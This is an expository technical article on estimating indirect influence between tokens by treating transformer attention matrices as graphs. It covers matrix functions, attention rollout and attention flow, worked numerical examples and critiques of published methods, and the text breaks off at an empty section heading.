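# Estimating indirect influence between tokens by treating transformer attention matrices as graphs

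## Attention matrices as graphs, and what matrix functions compute on them

A transformer language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. In doing so it computes attention weights, which set how strongly each token draws on itself and on the tokens before it. Someone who wants to know which parts of a prompt an answer depended on, for instance to debug or audit the model, can look at these weights with almost no extra computation, since the model computes them anyway. But each weight covers only one step. A number in the prompt may shape an intermediate line of working, and that line may shape the answer, while the answer's weight on the number stays close to zero. Since 2020 researchers have proposed several methods to estimate this indirect influence by treating the weights as edges of a graph and combining them along chains of tokens.

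The results of any such method depend heavily on what counts as a node of the graph and how much weight long chains get relative to short ones. Changing either choice can change which token ranks highest, even when the underlying weights stay the same.

### Tokens, heads and layers

The model first turns every token into a vector, its hidden state, and then updates these vectors layer by layer. GPT-3 has 96 layers; Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model on which several of the later experiments ran, has 28. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) gives the update in compact form. The state of token i after layer l is

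h_i(l) = h_i(l−1) + a_i(l) + m_i(l).

Here a_i(l) is the attention output, which depends on the states of tokens 1 to i after the previous layer, and m_i(l) is the output of a feed-forward network (an MLP) that acts on token i alone. The remaining term, h_i(l−1), is the old state, which the residual connection passes through unchanged, so the layer only adds to it.

Within one pass through the model, attention is the only operation that moves information between tokens, and it uses several heads that run in parallel. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a head's work in three steps. The head first computes a value vector v_j from the state of each token j. For each token i, it then sums A_ij v_j over all j. Finally, it maps this sum back into the space of hidden states and adds it to the state of token i. The weights A_ij form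 the head's attention matrix A, whose row i lists how strongly token i attends to each token j. A softmax produces each row by turning arbitrary scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. The causal mask removes every weight on a later token, so A is lower triangular, and its first row is always (1, 0, 0, ...) because the first token can attend only to itself.

Elhage and colleagues also give the main reason for treating attention matrices as a graph. They consider small models that have attention but no MLPs, record the attention weights from one run, and hold those weights fixed. The model's output scores are then a linear function of the input tokens, computed as a product with one factor per layer. Expanding this product gives a sum with one term for every end-to-end path through the model. Adding up weights along paths is therefore exact in this setting, provided one also tracks what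 each head does to the vectors it moves. In a full model it is an approximation, because there are MLPs and because changing an early token also changes the attention weights in later layers, which holding the weights fixed ignores.

### The layered graph and the token graph

Any square matrix of non-negative numbers defines a weighted graph, with one node per row and an edge wherever an entry is above zero. Edges here point in the direction information travels, so A_ij is the weight of the edge from the source token j to the attending token i.

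The layered graph, which keeps the layers separate, is the closest to the model's computation. In *RIFT*, Jin, Dong and Li (2026) give each token one node per layer, so that node (l, i) represents token i after layer l and layer 0 holds the input vectors. An edge runs from (l−1, j) to (l, i) for every j ≤ i. Its weight comes from the attention weight A_ij of layer l, averaged over heads, and the edge from a token to itself gets an additional share for the residual connection. Every route from the bottom to the top has as many edges as the model has layers, and since softmax weights are always positive, every token has a route to every later one. For 200 tokens and 28 layers, the graph already has 5,800 nodes and about 563,000 edges.

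The token graph has one node per token and nothing else. For the same 200 tokens that leaves 19,900 edges between distinct tokens, which makes long responses far easier to handle. The simplest version uses a single attention matrix, from one head or one layer. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, merge many matrices into one by averaging attention over layers and heads. The edge weights need not be attention weights at all. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, accept the scores of any method that rates how much each earlier token affected the choice of a generated token, while Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, measure how well the vector that one token contributes lines up with the update another token receives, and average that over layers. (Dong and colleagues and Yuan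 and colleagues write the source as the row, so their matrices are upper triangular; transposing them gives the form used here.)

### Powers of a matrix add up walks

Entry (i, j) of A² is the sum of A_im A_mj over all tokens m. Each term is the weight of a two-step chain in which i attends to m and m attends to j. This weight is the product of the two edge weights, so one small edge weight makes the whole chain's weight small. If the entries of A^(k−1) hold the total weight of all chains with k−1 steps, multiplying by A adds one step to each chain, so entry (i, j) of A^k holds the total weight of all k-step chains from j to i. These chains are called walks in graph theory, and they may visit the same node more than once.

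*An integrative dynamical perspective for graph theory* (Zamora-López and Gilson, 2023) gives a physical picture of matrix powers. One unit of some quantity starts on token j. In every round, each token sends what it holds along all its outgoing edges, multiplied by the edge weights. After k rounds, token i holds (A^k)_ij. Zamora-López and Gilson argue that anyone who computes matrix powers has adopted this cascade as a model of the system, often without noticing, and that other systems may need other models. They recommend choosing the propagation model first, based on what is known about the real system, and then deriving the measure from it.

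In the cascade, tokens send out different total amounts because each row of an attention matrix sums to 1 but the columns do not. A token that many later tokens read heavily sends out more than it holds, and a token that nobody reads sends out almost nothing. The same numbers are simpler to interpret in the opposite direction, as a random walk from reader to source in which a walker at token i steps to token j with probability A_ij. Each row sums to 1, so these are valid probabilities, and (A^k)_ij is the probability that a walker who starts at i is at j after k steps.

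Indirect influence can run over walks of many lengths, so one needs a rule for combining the powers. A matrix function supplies it:

f(A) = c₀I + c₁A + c₂A² + c₃A³ + ...

The coefficient c_k is the weight given to walks of k steps. (The term c₀I affects only a token's influence on itself, and one can drop it.) The well-known functions differ only in these coefficients.

For the resolvent, c_k is g^k, where the user picks the discount g. The series then sums to (I − gA)⁻¹. Leo Katz introduced this weighting in 1953 to measure influence in social networks (Bartolucci, Caravelli and colleagues, 2024, *Distribution of centrality measures on undirected random networks via cavity method*), and network scientists still call the resulting score Katz centrality. The series converges only if g is below the reciprocal of the matrix's largest eigenvalue. *The effect of the Katz parameter on node ranking*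 (Rehm, Matar and colleagues, 2022) states the same condition for weighted directed networks, the kind that attention matrices define.

For the exponential, c_k is β^k divided by k factorial, and the series always converges. Network scientists call the resulting scores communicability. Zamora-López and Gilson derive them from a cascade that runs in continuous time instead of in rounds. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) contrasts the resolvent's geometric decay with the exponential's factorial decay. With β = 1, the exponential gives walks of one, two, three and four steps the weights 1, 1/2, 1/6 and 1/24. With g = 0.5, the resolvent's weights relative to its one-step weight are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, so the two differ only from the third step on.

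The stationary vector is the distribution p that satisfies pA = p, which a random walker settles into after many steps. It depends only on the limit of A^k as k grows, so short walks don't affect it. On an unmodified causal attention matrix, the walker always ends up on the first token, which makes the plain stationary vector useless for ranking. In PageRank, Google's score for web pages, the walker restarts from a fresh point at random intervals. This discounts longer walks geometrically, which puts PageRank in the same family as the resolvent.

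*On the limiting behavior of parameter-dependent network centrality measures* (2013) proves that the rankings from the exponential and the resolvent both approach the ranking by degree, or number of direct connections, as the parameter goes to zero. At the upper end of the permitted range, both approach the ranking by the leading eigenvector, which depends on the whole graph. In between, the scores change smoothly, but the rankings can change abruptly when two nodes swap places at a particular parameter value.

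### Series that end and series that do not

If a matrix A is strictly lower triangular, with zeros on the diagonal as well as above it, then every step of a walk goes back by at least one position. A walk among n tokens therefore has at most n−1 steps, so Aⁿ and all higher powers are zero, which makes A nilpotent.

The infinite series is then finite, and the closed form holds for any g, including g ≥ 1. Yuan and colleagues prove this by multiplying the sum S = I + gA + g²A² + ... + g^(n−1)A^(n−1) by (I − gA). The intermediate terms cancel, leaving I − gⁿAⁿ, which equals I because Aⁿ = 0. S is therefore the inverse of (I − gA). There is no ceiling on g because all eigenvalues of a nilpotent matrix are zero. For the same reason, the ranking has no leading eigenvector to approach as g grows, and the longest available walks dominate it instead.

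In practice, a causal attention matrix is not nilpotent, because each token can attend to itself. Its diagonal entries are positive, so a walk can stay on one token for any number of steps, and no power of the matrix is zero. The eigenvalues of a triangular matrix are its diagonal entries, so the first row (1, 0, 0, ...) gives an eigenvalue of 1. The resolvent series therefore converges only for g below 1. At g = 1, the first row of I − A is all zeros, so the matrix has no inverse.

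The self-loops can dominate the result. In a two-token example, token 2 reads token 1 and itself with weight 0.5 each. The only edge between the tokens runs from token 1 to token 2, so there is no indirect route. But the resolvent puts the influence of token 1 on token 2 at 0.67 for g = 0.5, 8.2 for g = 0.9 and 98 for g = 0.99. All of this growth comes from walks that repeat the self-loops. A method must remove the diagonal before adding up all paths without a discount, as both Walker and Ewetz, and Yuan and colleagues, do when constructing their matrices.

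### A four-token example

Let tokens 1 and 2 be the prompt and tokens 3 and 4 the generated text. Row 3 of the matrix is (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0) and row 4 is (0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0). Rows 1 and 2 are all zeros because nothing in this graph influences the prompt. Walker and Ewetz's matrix has the same form, with prompt rows of zeros and generated rows that sum to 1.

Prompt token 2 has more direct influence on token 4 than prompt token 1 does, with edge weights of 0.3 and 0.1. But token 4 relies mostly on token 3, which relies mostly on token 1. The two-step walk from token 1 therefore has weight 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, while the one from token 2 has weight 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. No walk has more than two steps, because A³ is zero.

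| Rule | Weight on one-step walks | Weight on two-step walks | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct edge only | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Undiscounted sum | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Resolvent, g = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Exponential, β = 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

The undiscounted sum reverses the direct order, and both discounted functions restore it. The two undiscounted scores add up to 1 because they are the probabilities that a random walk that starts at token 4 and repeatedly steps back to a source leaves the generated text at token 1 or at token 2.

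In this small graph, the ranking depends only on r, the ratio of the weight of a two-step walk to that of a one-step walk. Token 1 ranks first when 0.1 + 0.48r exceeds 0.3 + 0.12r, which happens when r is above 5/9. For the resolvent, r equals g, so g = 0.5 puts token 2 first and g = 0.6 puts token 1 first. For the exponential, r is β/2, and the order flips at a β of about 1.1. Each function can produce either ranking depending on its parameter, so neither is inherently conservative.

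The parameter also affects rankings in real networks. Rehm and colleagues applied Katz scores to a NASA network of 99 medical conditions that astronauts might develop, with 1,078 edges giving the probability that one condition leads to another. When they lowered the parameter from 1 to 0.4, several of the ten most consequential conditions changed places and one dropped out of the ten. They also found that walks stopped affecting the ranking of clearly separated conditions at a length of five steps for the higher value and three for the lower. They conclude that no value is best in general and that the choice should be based on which walk lengths are realistic in the application, which here depends on the length of the mission. For a transformer, the corresponding question is how information gets from one token to another, and it has two different answers.

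### Two channels of indirect influence

*Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) describes text generation as a repeated update that takes the newest token and the cache as inputs. The cache stores vectors that the model computed at every layer from the hidden states of all earlier tokens, so that later tokens can attend to them. An early token can influence a later one through either input.

In the hidden-state channel, an early token changes the hidden states of the words in between, but the words themselves stay the same. In "Anna rang because she was late", the hidden state of "she" can carry information about Anna, and a later token that attends to "she" receives that information. In the text channel, the early token changes which word the model generates, so all later tokens attend to a different word.

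A generated token can carry much less information than a hidden state. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that a token carries at most log₂|V| bits, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. That is under 16 bits for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, whereas a hidden state is a vector with thousands of components. But only layers above l can read a hidden state that layer l produced. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) makes the same observation about models that have to track a changing situation: a state that depends on the state at the previous token has to sit in a higher layer, so the model eventually runs out of layers. In a model with 28 layers, a chain of hidden-state reads has at most 28 steps. A generated token enters at the bottom layer and passes through every layer again, so chains through the generated text can be as long as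 the response.

*MEMENTO* (2026) provides experimental evidence that the hidden-state channel carries a good deal of information. Its model writes a short summary after each block of reasoning, and later tokens can attend to the summary but not to the block. The summary's cached states normally come from a pass in which the model could still see the block. In one comparison, the researchers kept the summary text identical but recomputed the cache from the prompt and summaries alone. Accuracy fell by 15 percentage points. Since the text was the same, the loss has to come from the hidden states. Part of it might be due to the recomputed states being unlike those the model was trained on, rather than to lost content, and the comparison does not separate the two.

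*Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) reports a related effect for caches that hold only a sliding window of recent tokens. Models could still use information from an earlier part of the prompt after its entries had left the cache, because tokens processed in the meantime had absorbed some of it. The experiments measured whether retrieval succeeded, but did not trace the information through particular layers or determine how much of the original content survives.

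Attribution methods usually examine both channels with one forward pass over the prompt and finished response. The hidden states in this pass match those from the original generation. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) tested this on six models by generating 30 tokens with a cache and again with full recomputation at every step, and the output was identical each time.

But a pass over finished text takes the generated words as given, which affects what an edge means. Row t of an attention matrix describes how the state at position t reads earlier tokens, and that state is used to predict token t+1. The model has already chosen token t by then, so chaining attention rows traces influence through hidden states. The rows in Walker and Ewetz instead describe how earlier tokens affected the choice of token t, so chaining them traces influence through the text. If one measures such an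 entry by altering token i and leaving the rest of the text unchanged, the entry already includes every hidden-state route from i to the prediction, including routes through other tokens. "Direct" influence on that graph therefore means influence that does not depend on a change in the words between.

### Merging layers loses their order

Averaging attention over layers can create false indirect connections in a token graph, because only higher layers can read a state. Suppose that token k attends to token j at layer 5, and j attends to token i only at layer 20. At layer 5, k receives the state of j after layer 4, which contains nothing from i, so nothing passes from i to k by this route. The averaged matrix still has positive entries for k attending to j and for j attending to i, and squaring the matrix multiplies them, so the result has a positive entry linking i to k. If j attended to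 i at layer 5 and k attended to j at layer 20, the route would be real, but the averaged matrix would be the same.

A model with two layers shows what goes wrong in the algebra. Let A₁ and A₂ be the attention matrices of the lower and the upper layer. The square of their average is

¼(A₁² + A₁A₂ + A₂A₁ + A₂²).

Only A₂A₁ corresponds to something the model does, which is to have the upper layer attend to the lower layer's output. A₁² and A₂² apply one layer twice, and A₁A₂ applies the layers in reverse order. Powers of a single attention matrix have the same problem, since they describe a model that runs one layer repeatedly with fixed attention weights.

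A k-step walk on the average of L attention matrices expands into L^k terms, one for each way of assigning layers to steps. The model can carry out only the terms in which the layers rise from source to target, and their share shrinks quickly as the walk gets longer. With 28 layers, they make up 378 of 784 terms (48%) for two steps, 15% for three steps and about 0.6% for five. These shares count every term equally, regardless of its weight, so the error from the other terms could be larger or smaller in a given model.

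The same problem is well known in research on networks that change over time, where time steps correspond to layers. *Higher-Order Aggregate Networks in the Analysis of Temporal Networks* (2015) gives two temporal networks that produce the same aggregated graph, although only one contains a path from the first node to the last. *Dynamic Network Centrality Summarizes Learning in the Human Brain* (2012) notes that averaging over time before computing Katz scores can give significantly different results from a calculation that respects the order. Researchers in that field instead multiply the matrices in sequence because, as *Graph Metrics for Temporal Networks* (2013) explains, the product counts only walks that respect time. For a transformer, this amounts to working with the layered graph. A popular variant, the product of resolvents in *Dynamic communicability and epidemic spread* (2016),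 would also count walks that a transformer doesn't allow, because it permits several steps within one time step and a transformer permits only one per layer.

The counting argument also bears on the choice of function. For a deep model, the legitimate share of k-step terms is close to 1/k!, which is the discount the exponential applies. If every layer had the same attention matrix A, the layers and their residual connections would together give (I + A)^L, which is close to the exponential of LA for walks much shorter than L. A factorial discount therefore has some basis in how hidden states propagate, unlike a geometric one. However, the same argument implies that β should be about L, not 1. With 28 layers, (I + A)^L counts a two-step walk 13.5 times as much as a one-step walk, while the exponential with β = 1 counts it half as much. Real layers also differ a great deal from one another,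 which is why their order matters.

Graphs whose rows describe the choice of generated tokens are less affected by this problem, because any layer can read a word once it is in the text. In the example above, what j reads from i at layer 20 can still affect the model's prediction of the word after j, and k can read that word at layer 5. The information then reaches k through the new word instead of through j, as the averaged graph implies, and it travels through the text instead of the hidden states.

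## Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed the two methods that most later work builds on in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. They had noticed that attention weights in the upper layers of a small model were almost uniform and gave little information about the input. By that depth, each hidden state mixes information from many tokens, so the weight on position j measures attention to that mixture rather than to the word at j alone. Both methods therefore trace attention back through the lower layers to the input tokens. They use only the attention weights, which is equivalent to assuming that heads pass states on unchanged.

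### Rollout multiplies the layers

Attention rollout first averages the attention matrices of all heads in a layer. It then accounts for the residual connection. If V holds the hidden states and the attention output is AV, the layer produces V + AV = (A + I)V. Abnar and Zuidema rescale this so that each row sums to 1 again, which gives

W = 0.5(A + I).

Finally, rollout multiplies these matrices from the top layer down to the first. Entry (t, s) of W_L ⋯ W₂W₁ is the score of source token s for target token t. This score is the sum, over all routes from s to t in the layered graph, of the product of the edge weights along each route.

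For two layers, the product expands into ¼(A₂A₁ + A₂ + A₁ + I). The four terms represent, in order, a chain of two reads, a single read at the upper layer, a single read at the lower layer, and no read. The impossible term A₁A₂ does not appear, so rollout avoids the false connections that averaging over layers creates.

The factor 0.5 is a strong assumption. It gives the old state and the attention output equal weight at every layer, so a route takes an attention step, which may be a token attending to itself, at half of the layers on average. In a 28-layer model, the average is 14 steps, and routes with five or fewer hold only about 0.05% of the total weight. If the real attention outputs are small compared with the states they are added to, rollout greatly overestimates how much the tokens mix.

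To study a single head, Abnar and Zuidema multiply its attention matrix by the rollout of the layers below, where they average the heads. Tracing one head separately through every layer would be wrong because each layer combines the outputs of its heads. Rollout has since become popular, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, counts it as one of two standard methods for transformers.

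### Flow treats weights as capacities

Attention flow uses the same layered graph and matrices W, but treats each edge weight as a capacity. A flow assigns each edge an amount no greater than its capacity, and every node between the source and the target must pass on exactly what it receives. A source token's score is the largest amount that can flow from it to the target.

A single route can carry only as much flow as its lowest-capacity edge allows, so its weight is the minimum of its edge weights, not their product. Adding these minima over all routes can overstate the total flow, because routes that share an edge also share its capacity. A maximum-flow algorithm allocates that capacity among the routes to maximize the total.

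Take three tokens and two layers, with token 3 as the target. In layer 1, token 2 reads tokens 1 and 2 with weights 0.6 and 0.4, and token 3 reads the three tokens with weights 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. In layer 2, token 3 reads them with weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Adding the identity and halving gives these rows:

- W₁: (1, 0, 0), (0.3, 0.7, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8)
- W₂, row 3: (0.1, 0.3, 0.6)

Six routes lead to token 3 at the top.

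| Source | Position after layer 1 | Edge weights | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | Token 1 | 1.0, 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Token 1 | Token 2 | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Token 1 | Token 3 | 0.1, 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Token 2 | Token 2 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Token 2 | Token 3 | 0.1, 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Token 3 | Token 3 | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

With only two layers, no two routes from the same source share an edge, so the maximum flow is the sum of the smallest weight on each route. Rollout gives tokens 1, 2 and 3 scores of 0.25, 0.27 and 0.48, while flow gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6. The two methods therefore rank tokens 1 and 2 in opposite orders.

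The reversal comes from the routes through token 2's middle position. Token 2 reaches that position with weight 0.7 and token 1 with weight 0.3, but the next edge has a capacity of only 0.3. Both routes therefore have a flow of 0.3, while rollout multiplies the weights along each route, which gives 0.21 for token 2 and 0.09 for token 1. Rollout scores for one target always sum to 1, but the flows here sum to 1.5, although the edges into the target have a total capacity of 1. This is possible because each source's flow is calculated separately, with the full capacity of the network available to it.

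### What the two methods cost

For a model with d layers and n tokens, Abnar and Zuidema state a time complexity of O(d n²) for rollout and O(d² n⁴) for flow. The rollout figure is too low for the full calculation, because ordinary multiplication of two n × n matrices takes about n³ multiplications, so the product over all layers takes O(d n³). The figure is correct for a single target token, because one can start with that token's row of the top matrix and multiply it by each lower matrix in turn, which takes n² multiplications per step.

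For 200 tokens and 28 layers, rollout takes about 1.1 million multiplications for one target token and about 220 million for the full product. The bound for flow is the square of the number of edges, or about 1.3 trillion steps. Actual running times can be far below this bound, but the gap between the two methods explains why flow is rarely used on long prompts.

### The original experiments

In Abnar and Zuidema's main test, a model reads a sentence up to its verb, such as "the key to the cabinets", and predicts whether the verb is singular or plural. The task has a clear right answer, and the model should rely on "key" and ignore "cabinets". Abnar and Zuidema trained a transformer with 6 layers, 8 heads, hidden states of size 128 and no causal mask. It predicted the verb's number from the final state of a special classification token (CLS), with an accuracy of 0.96.

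They compared the attention scores of this CLS token with two other measures of importance. The first, blank-out, replaces one input token at a time with an "unknown" symbol and records how much the probability of the correct class changes. The second is the gradient of the output with respect to each input token. The table gives mean Spearman correlations over 2,000 test sentences for scores computed up to each layer.

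| Layer | Blank-out: raw | Rollout | Flow | Gradients: raw | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 | −0.06 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| 4 | −0.09 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

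At the top layer, both methods clearly beat raw attention. Abnar and Zuidema conclude that flow is more reliable and suggest that its looser treatment of the weights helps because the underlying assumptions are so rough. The evidence that flow is more reliable is mixed. Flow reaches its final level by layer 3 or 4, well before rollout does, and its scores on gradients stay higher, but on blank-out the two are about equal by the top layer.

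The first row of the table deserves more attention than it usually gets. Raw attention in layer 1 matches blank-out about as well as rollout or flow does after all six layers. So the two methods improve greatly on raw attention from the top layer but hardly at all on raw attention from the best layer, at least by this measure. (Someone without blank-out scores wouldn't know which layer that is.)

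Rollout and flow also start oddly low, at 0.32, compared with 0.69 for raw attention. In layer 1 they differ from raw attention only in the extra weight from CLS to itself, which cannot change the order of the other tokens. The drop presumably occurs because the rankings include CLS, which the residual term pushes to the top. That extra weight fades in higher layers, so some of the improvement with depth may come from CLS moving back down the ranking.

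The differences nearly disappeared on a pretrained model. Abnar and Zuidema took DistilBERT, a compact encoder, fine-tuned for sentiment analysis on the SST-2 dataset, and compared the scores with gradients on 100 samples. At the last layer, the correlations were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, with a spread of about 0.2 between samples. They also illustrated the methods on two sentences, too few for a test, in which BERT resolves a masked pronoun. Rollout and flow both matched the model's preferred pronoun in "The author talked to Sara about [his/her] book", but only flow did in "Mary convinced John of [his/her] love".

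A larger comparison on encoders favours flow over rollout. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, masked between 10% and 90% of the tokens, highest scores first, and averaged the drop in the probability of the predicted class. Flow on plain attention weights beat raw attention on four of the five text classification datasets, while rollout did worse than raw attention on four. On Yelp reviews, the average drop was 0.398 for flow, 0.383 for raw attention and 0.260 for rollout. Their variant, which multiplies each attention weight by its gradient before computing the flow, came first on every dataset except Yelp. The weaknesses of plain flow therefore seem to come largely from its edge weights.

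### Flow in decoders

All of these models were encoders, in which every token can attend to every other. Current chat models are decoders with a causal mask, and results on them have been much worse. Jin and colleagues found that on Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models, both scores mostly track a token's position. Abnar and Zuidema had warned that a mask shifts attention toward the first tokens and would bias both methods toward them. They recommended normalising for the range of tokens that each position can read, but did not give a formula.

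In *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) adapted attention flow to decoders. Their network has an edge from one token to another only if the mask allows it, and the target is the top-layer state from which the model predicts the next token. To correct for position, they require every source token to score c when every edge has capacity c. This is sensible because a token's place in the sequence is the only advantage it can have in such a network.

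The published formula does not meet this requirement. It divides each flow by 1 + (O − (n − m)) − m, where O is the number of tokens, n is the position of the predicted token and m is the position of the source. The two m's cancel, leaving O − n + 1. For a given prediction, every source therefore has the same divisor, so the correction cannot change the ranking of sources.

Jin and colleagues proved that, with equal capacities c and at least two layers, the maximum flow from position s to position t is c(t − s + 1). The source has one usable edge to each position from s to t, and the flow on each edge can stay at that position until the last layer, then cross to the target. The divisor should therefore be t − s + 1, or n − m in Metzger and colleagues' notation, which gives every source the score c. In the three-token example, the divisors are 3, 2 and 1, which turn the flows of 0.5, 0.4 and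 0.6 into 0.17, 0.20 and 0.60. Token 2 now ranks above token 1, as it does under rollout.

The printed formula may be a mistake that isn't in their software. But Metzger and colleagues also describe the bias as favouring later tokens, which is the opposite of what the equal-capacity case implies for sources. In their experiments with GPT-2 and DialoGPT, the first token contributed most to the flow regardless of input. They suggest that DialoGPT learned this from short Reddit conversations. An ineffective correction would produce the same pattern, as would a real tendency of the models to attend heavily to the first token.

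Their other experiments are illustrations. When GPT-2 predicted "doctor" after "My name is John, my profession is", the flow shifted strongly to "profession". The calculation took 1.4 to 2.1 seconds on a personal computer for a prompt of fewer than a dozen words. For larger inputs, they suggest skipping layers, grouping tokens or averaging neighbouring layers, although averaging would bring back false connections.

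One of their examples is evidence against flow. A RoBERTa encoder fine-tuned for sentiment classified "John is a good killer" as negative with a probability of 0.89. Adding a smiling emoji at the end changed the prediction to positive, with a probability of 0.59, yet "killer" still had the highest flow of any ordinary token and the emoji had little. Some individual heads did direct all of their flow to the emoji, so averaging the heads may have hidden its influence.

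Metzger and colleagues also cover translation models, which have an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder for the output. They connect the top of the encoder to every layer of the decoder. *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation* (Tang, Rönchen and colleagues, 2021) had already computed flow in such models to find out why they sometimes drop a "not". Between English and Chinese, the average flow from negation words to the decoder was between 0.70 and 0.91, whether or not the translation kept the negation. The correlation between flow and outcome never exceeded 0.15 in absolute value.

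Tang and colleagues conclude that the information reached the decoder, which then failed to use it. That may be right, but it assumes that flow measures information. The same numbers would appear if flow were high for almost any source word. In either case, flow could not be used to distinguish the failures from the successes, and Tang and colleagues see little promise in using it to detect or repair dropped negations.

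### Are attention flows Shapley values?

*Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) adds a theoretical argument for attention flow to the experimental evidence, connecting it to the Shapley value from game theory. The Shapley value is a way to divide a payoff that several players earn together, given what every subset of them would earn. Each player's share is the amount that the player adds on joining, averaged over all orders in which the players could join. This is the only division that meets a short list of fairness conditions. For example, a player who never adds anything gets nothing, and two players who always add the same amount get equal shares.

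In their version, the players are tokens in one layer, and the payoff of a subset is the flow that passes through its members. They compute the maximum flow once, for the whole graph. Blocking a token then removes the flow through it and doesn't change the flow through the other tokens. A token therefore adds the same amount to any subset it joins, and that amount is its Shapley value.

Metzger and colleagues object that tokens in the same layer can compete for capacity on later edges. In the three-token example, token 1 can send 0.5 to the target on its own. If token 2 is already sending 0.4, adding token 1 raises the total only to 0.6, because both send flow through the same edge of capacity 0.3. Computing the maximum flow for every subset of tokens, then averaging the flow each token adds over all orders, gives Shapley values of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. These sum to the total flow of 1 and differ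 from the separate flows of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6.

Computing the flow only once avoids the competition, but Azarkhalili and Libbrecht point out that the maximum flow may not be unique. In the example, one maximum flow takes 0.5 from token 1, nothing from token 2 and 0.5 from token 3. Another takes 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Both deliver a total of 1, but they rank tokens 1 and 2 in opposite orders. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht built the same network in two equivalent ways, with the edges reversed in one of them, and got different attributions for every sentence they tried. Abnar and Zuidema's original method avoids this problem because it solves for one source and one target at a time and uses only the size of the maximum flow, which is always unique.

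Both groups of critics offer a repair. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht add a penalty that keeps the flow on each edge away from zero and from full capacity, which leaves a single solution. Metzger and colleagues compute a separate maximum flow for each token and define the payoff of a group as the sum of its members' flows. They call the resulting Shapley property trivial, and it is. Any list of scores consists of Shapley values if the payoff of a group is defined as the sum of its members' scores. Even rollout scores qualify under that definition, although Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that they cannot be Shapley values. (Their argument assumes that when a token is absent, the others receive the attention it would have had.)

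The fairness conditions hold for the division of flow but guarantee nothing about the model's behaviour, because the calculation does not use the model's output. Two models with identical attention matrices would get identical flows, even if their heads moved entirely different content and they gave different answers. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge part of this when they write that total flow reflects the model's confidence and not whether its prediction is correct, but they do not test the link to confidence.

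Their criticism of a rival method, removing one token at a time, is more convincing. If two tokens carry the same information and the model needs only one of them, removing either has no effect, so both get a score of zero. The blank-out scores that Abnar and Zuidema used as a benchmark have this problem.

### Attention products in graph transformers

Researchers also multiply attention across layers in models that don't process text. A graph transformer takes a network as input, such as scientific papers linked by citations, and treats each node as a token. *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs* (El, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) averages the heads and multiplies the layers to get one matrix of information flow between nodes, then checks whether this matrix resembles the input network. The models' task is to classify each node in seven datasets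 drawn from citation networks, Wikipedia and university websites.

El and colleagues kept only the strongest entries of the matrix, about as many as the input network has links, and used an F1 score to measure their overlap with those links, where 100% means a perfect match. Models that could attend freely to any node scored below 4% on every dataset, while models with a built-in preference for nearby nodes scored between 28% and 86%. On the datasets where linked nodes tend to belong to different classes, the two types of model often reached similar accuracy. El and colleagues take this as a sign that the two types solve the task in different ways. In the unconstrained models, they also found a few "reference nodes" that received high attention from all the others, and they suggest that the model classifies a node by comparing it with these.

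Their product, A₂A₁, differs from rollout only in that it doesn't add the identity, although the models have residual connections. It therefore counts only chains with an attention step at both layers. In the three-token example, it gives scores of 0.60, 0.28 and 0.12, while rollout gives 0.25, 0.27 and 0.48, so the token with the lowest score under rollout has the highest score here.

The multiplication itself can also account for some of the patterns. Each row of A₂A₁ is a weighted average of the rows of A₁, so the rows become more alike, and nodes that already receive attention from many others stand out more. El and colleagues report that reference nodes were more pronounced in two-layer models, which this averaging alone would produce. Multiplying two matrices that focus on neighbours also puts weight on neighbours of neighbours. That alone would lower the overlap with the input network,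 which fell from 84% with one layer to 49% with two on the Squirrel dataset of Wikipedia pages.

El and colleagues acknowledge that the product may miss non-linear interactions between layers, and that a single matrix may oversimplify what different heads and layers do. They also note that they studied only node classification, in models with at most two layers and two heads. They present the role of the reference nodes as a hypothesis; testing it would require changing those nodes and seeing whether the predictions change.

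## What an attention weight leaves out, and attempts to measure contributions instead

Rollout, flow and plain attention products all treat an attention weight as the amount that passes from one token to another. But the weight only scales a vector that the head adds to the receiving token's state. A large weight on a tiny vector changes little, and two vectors with large weights can cancel out if they point in opposite directions.

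### From a layer's update to rollout

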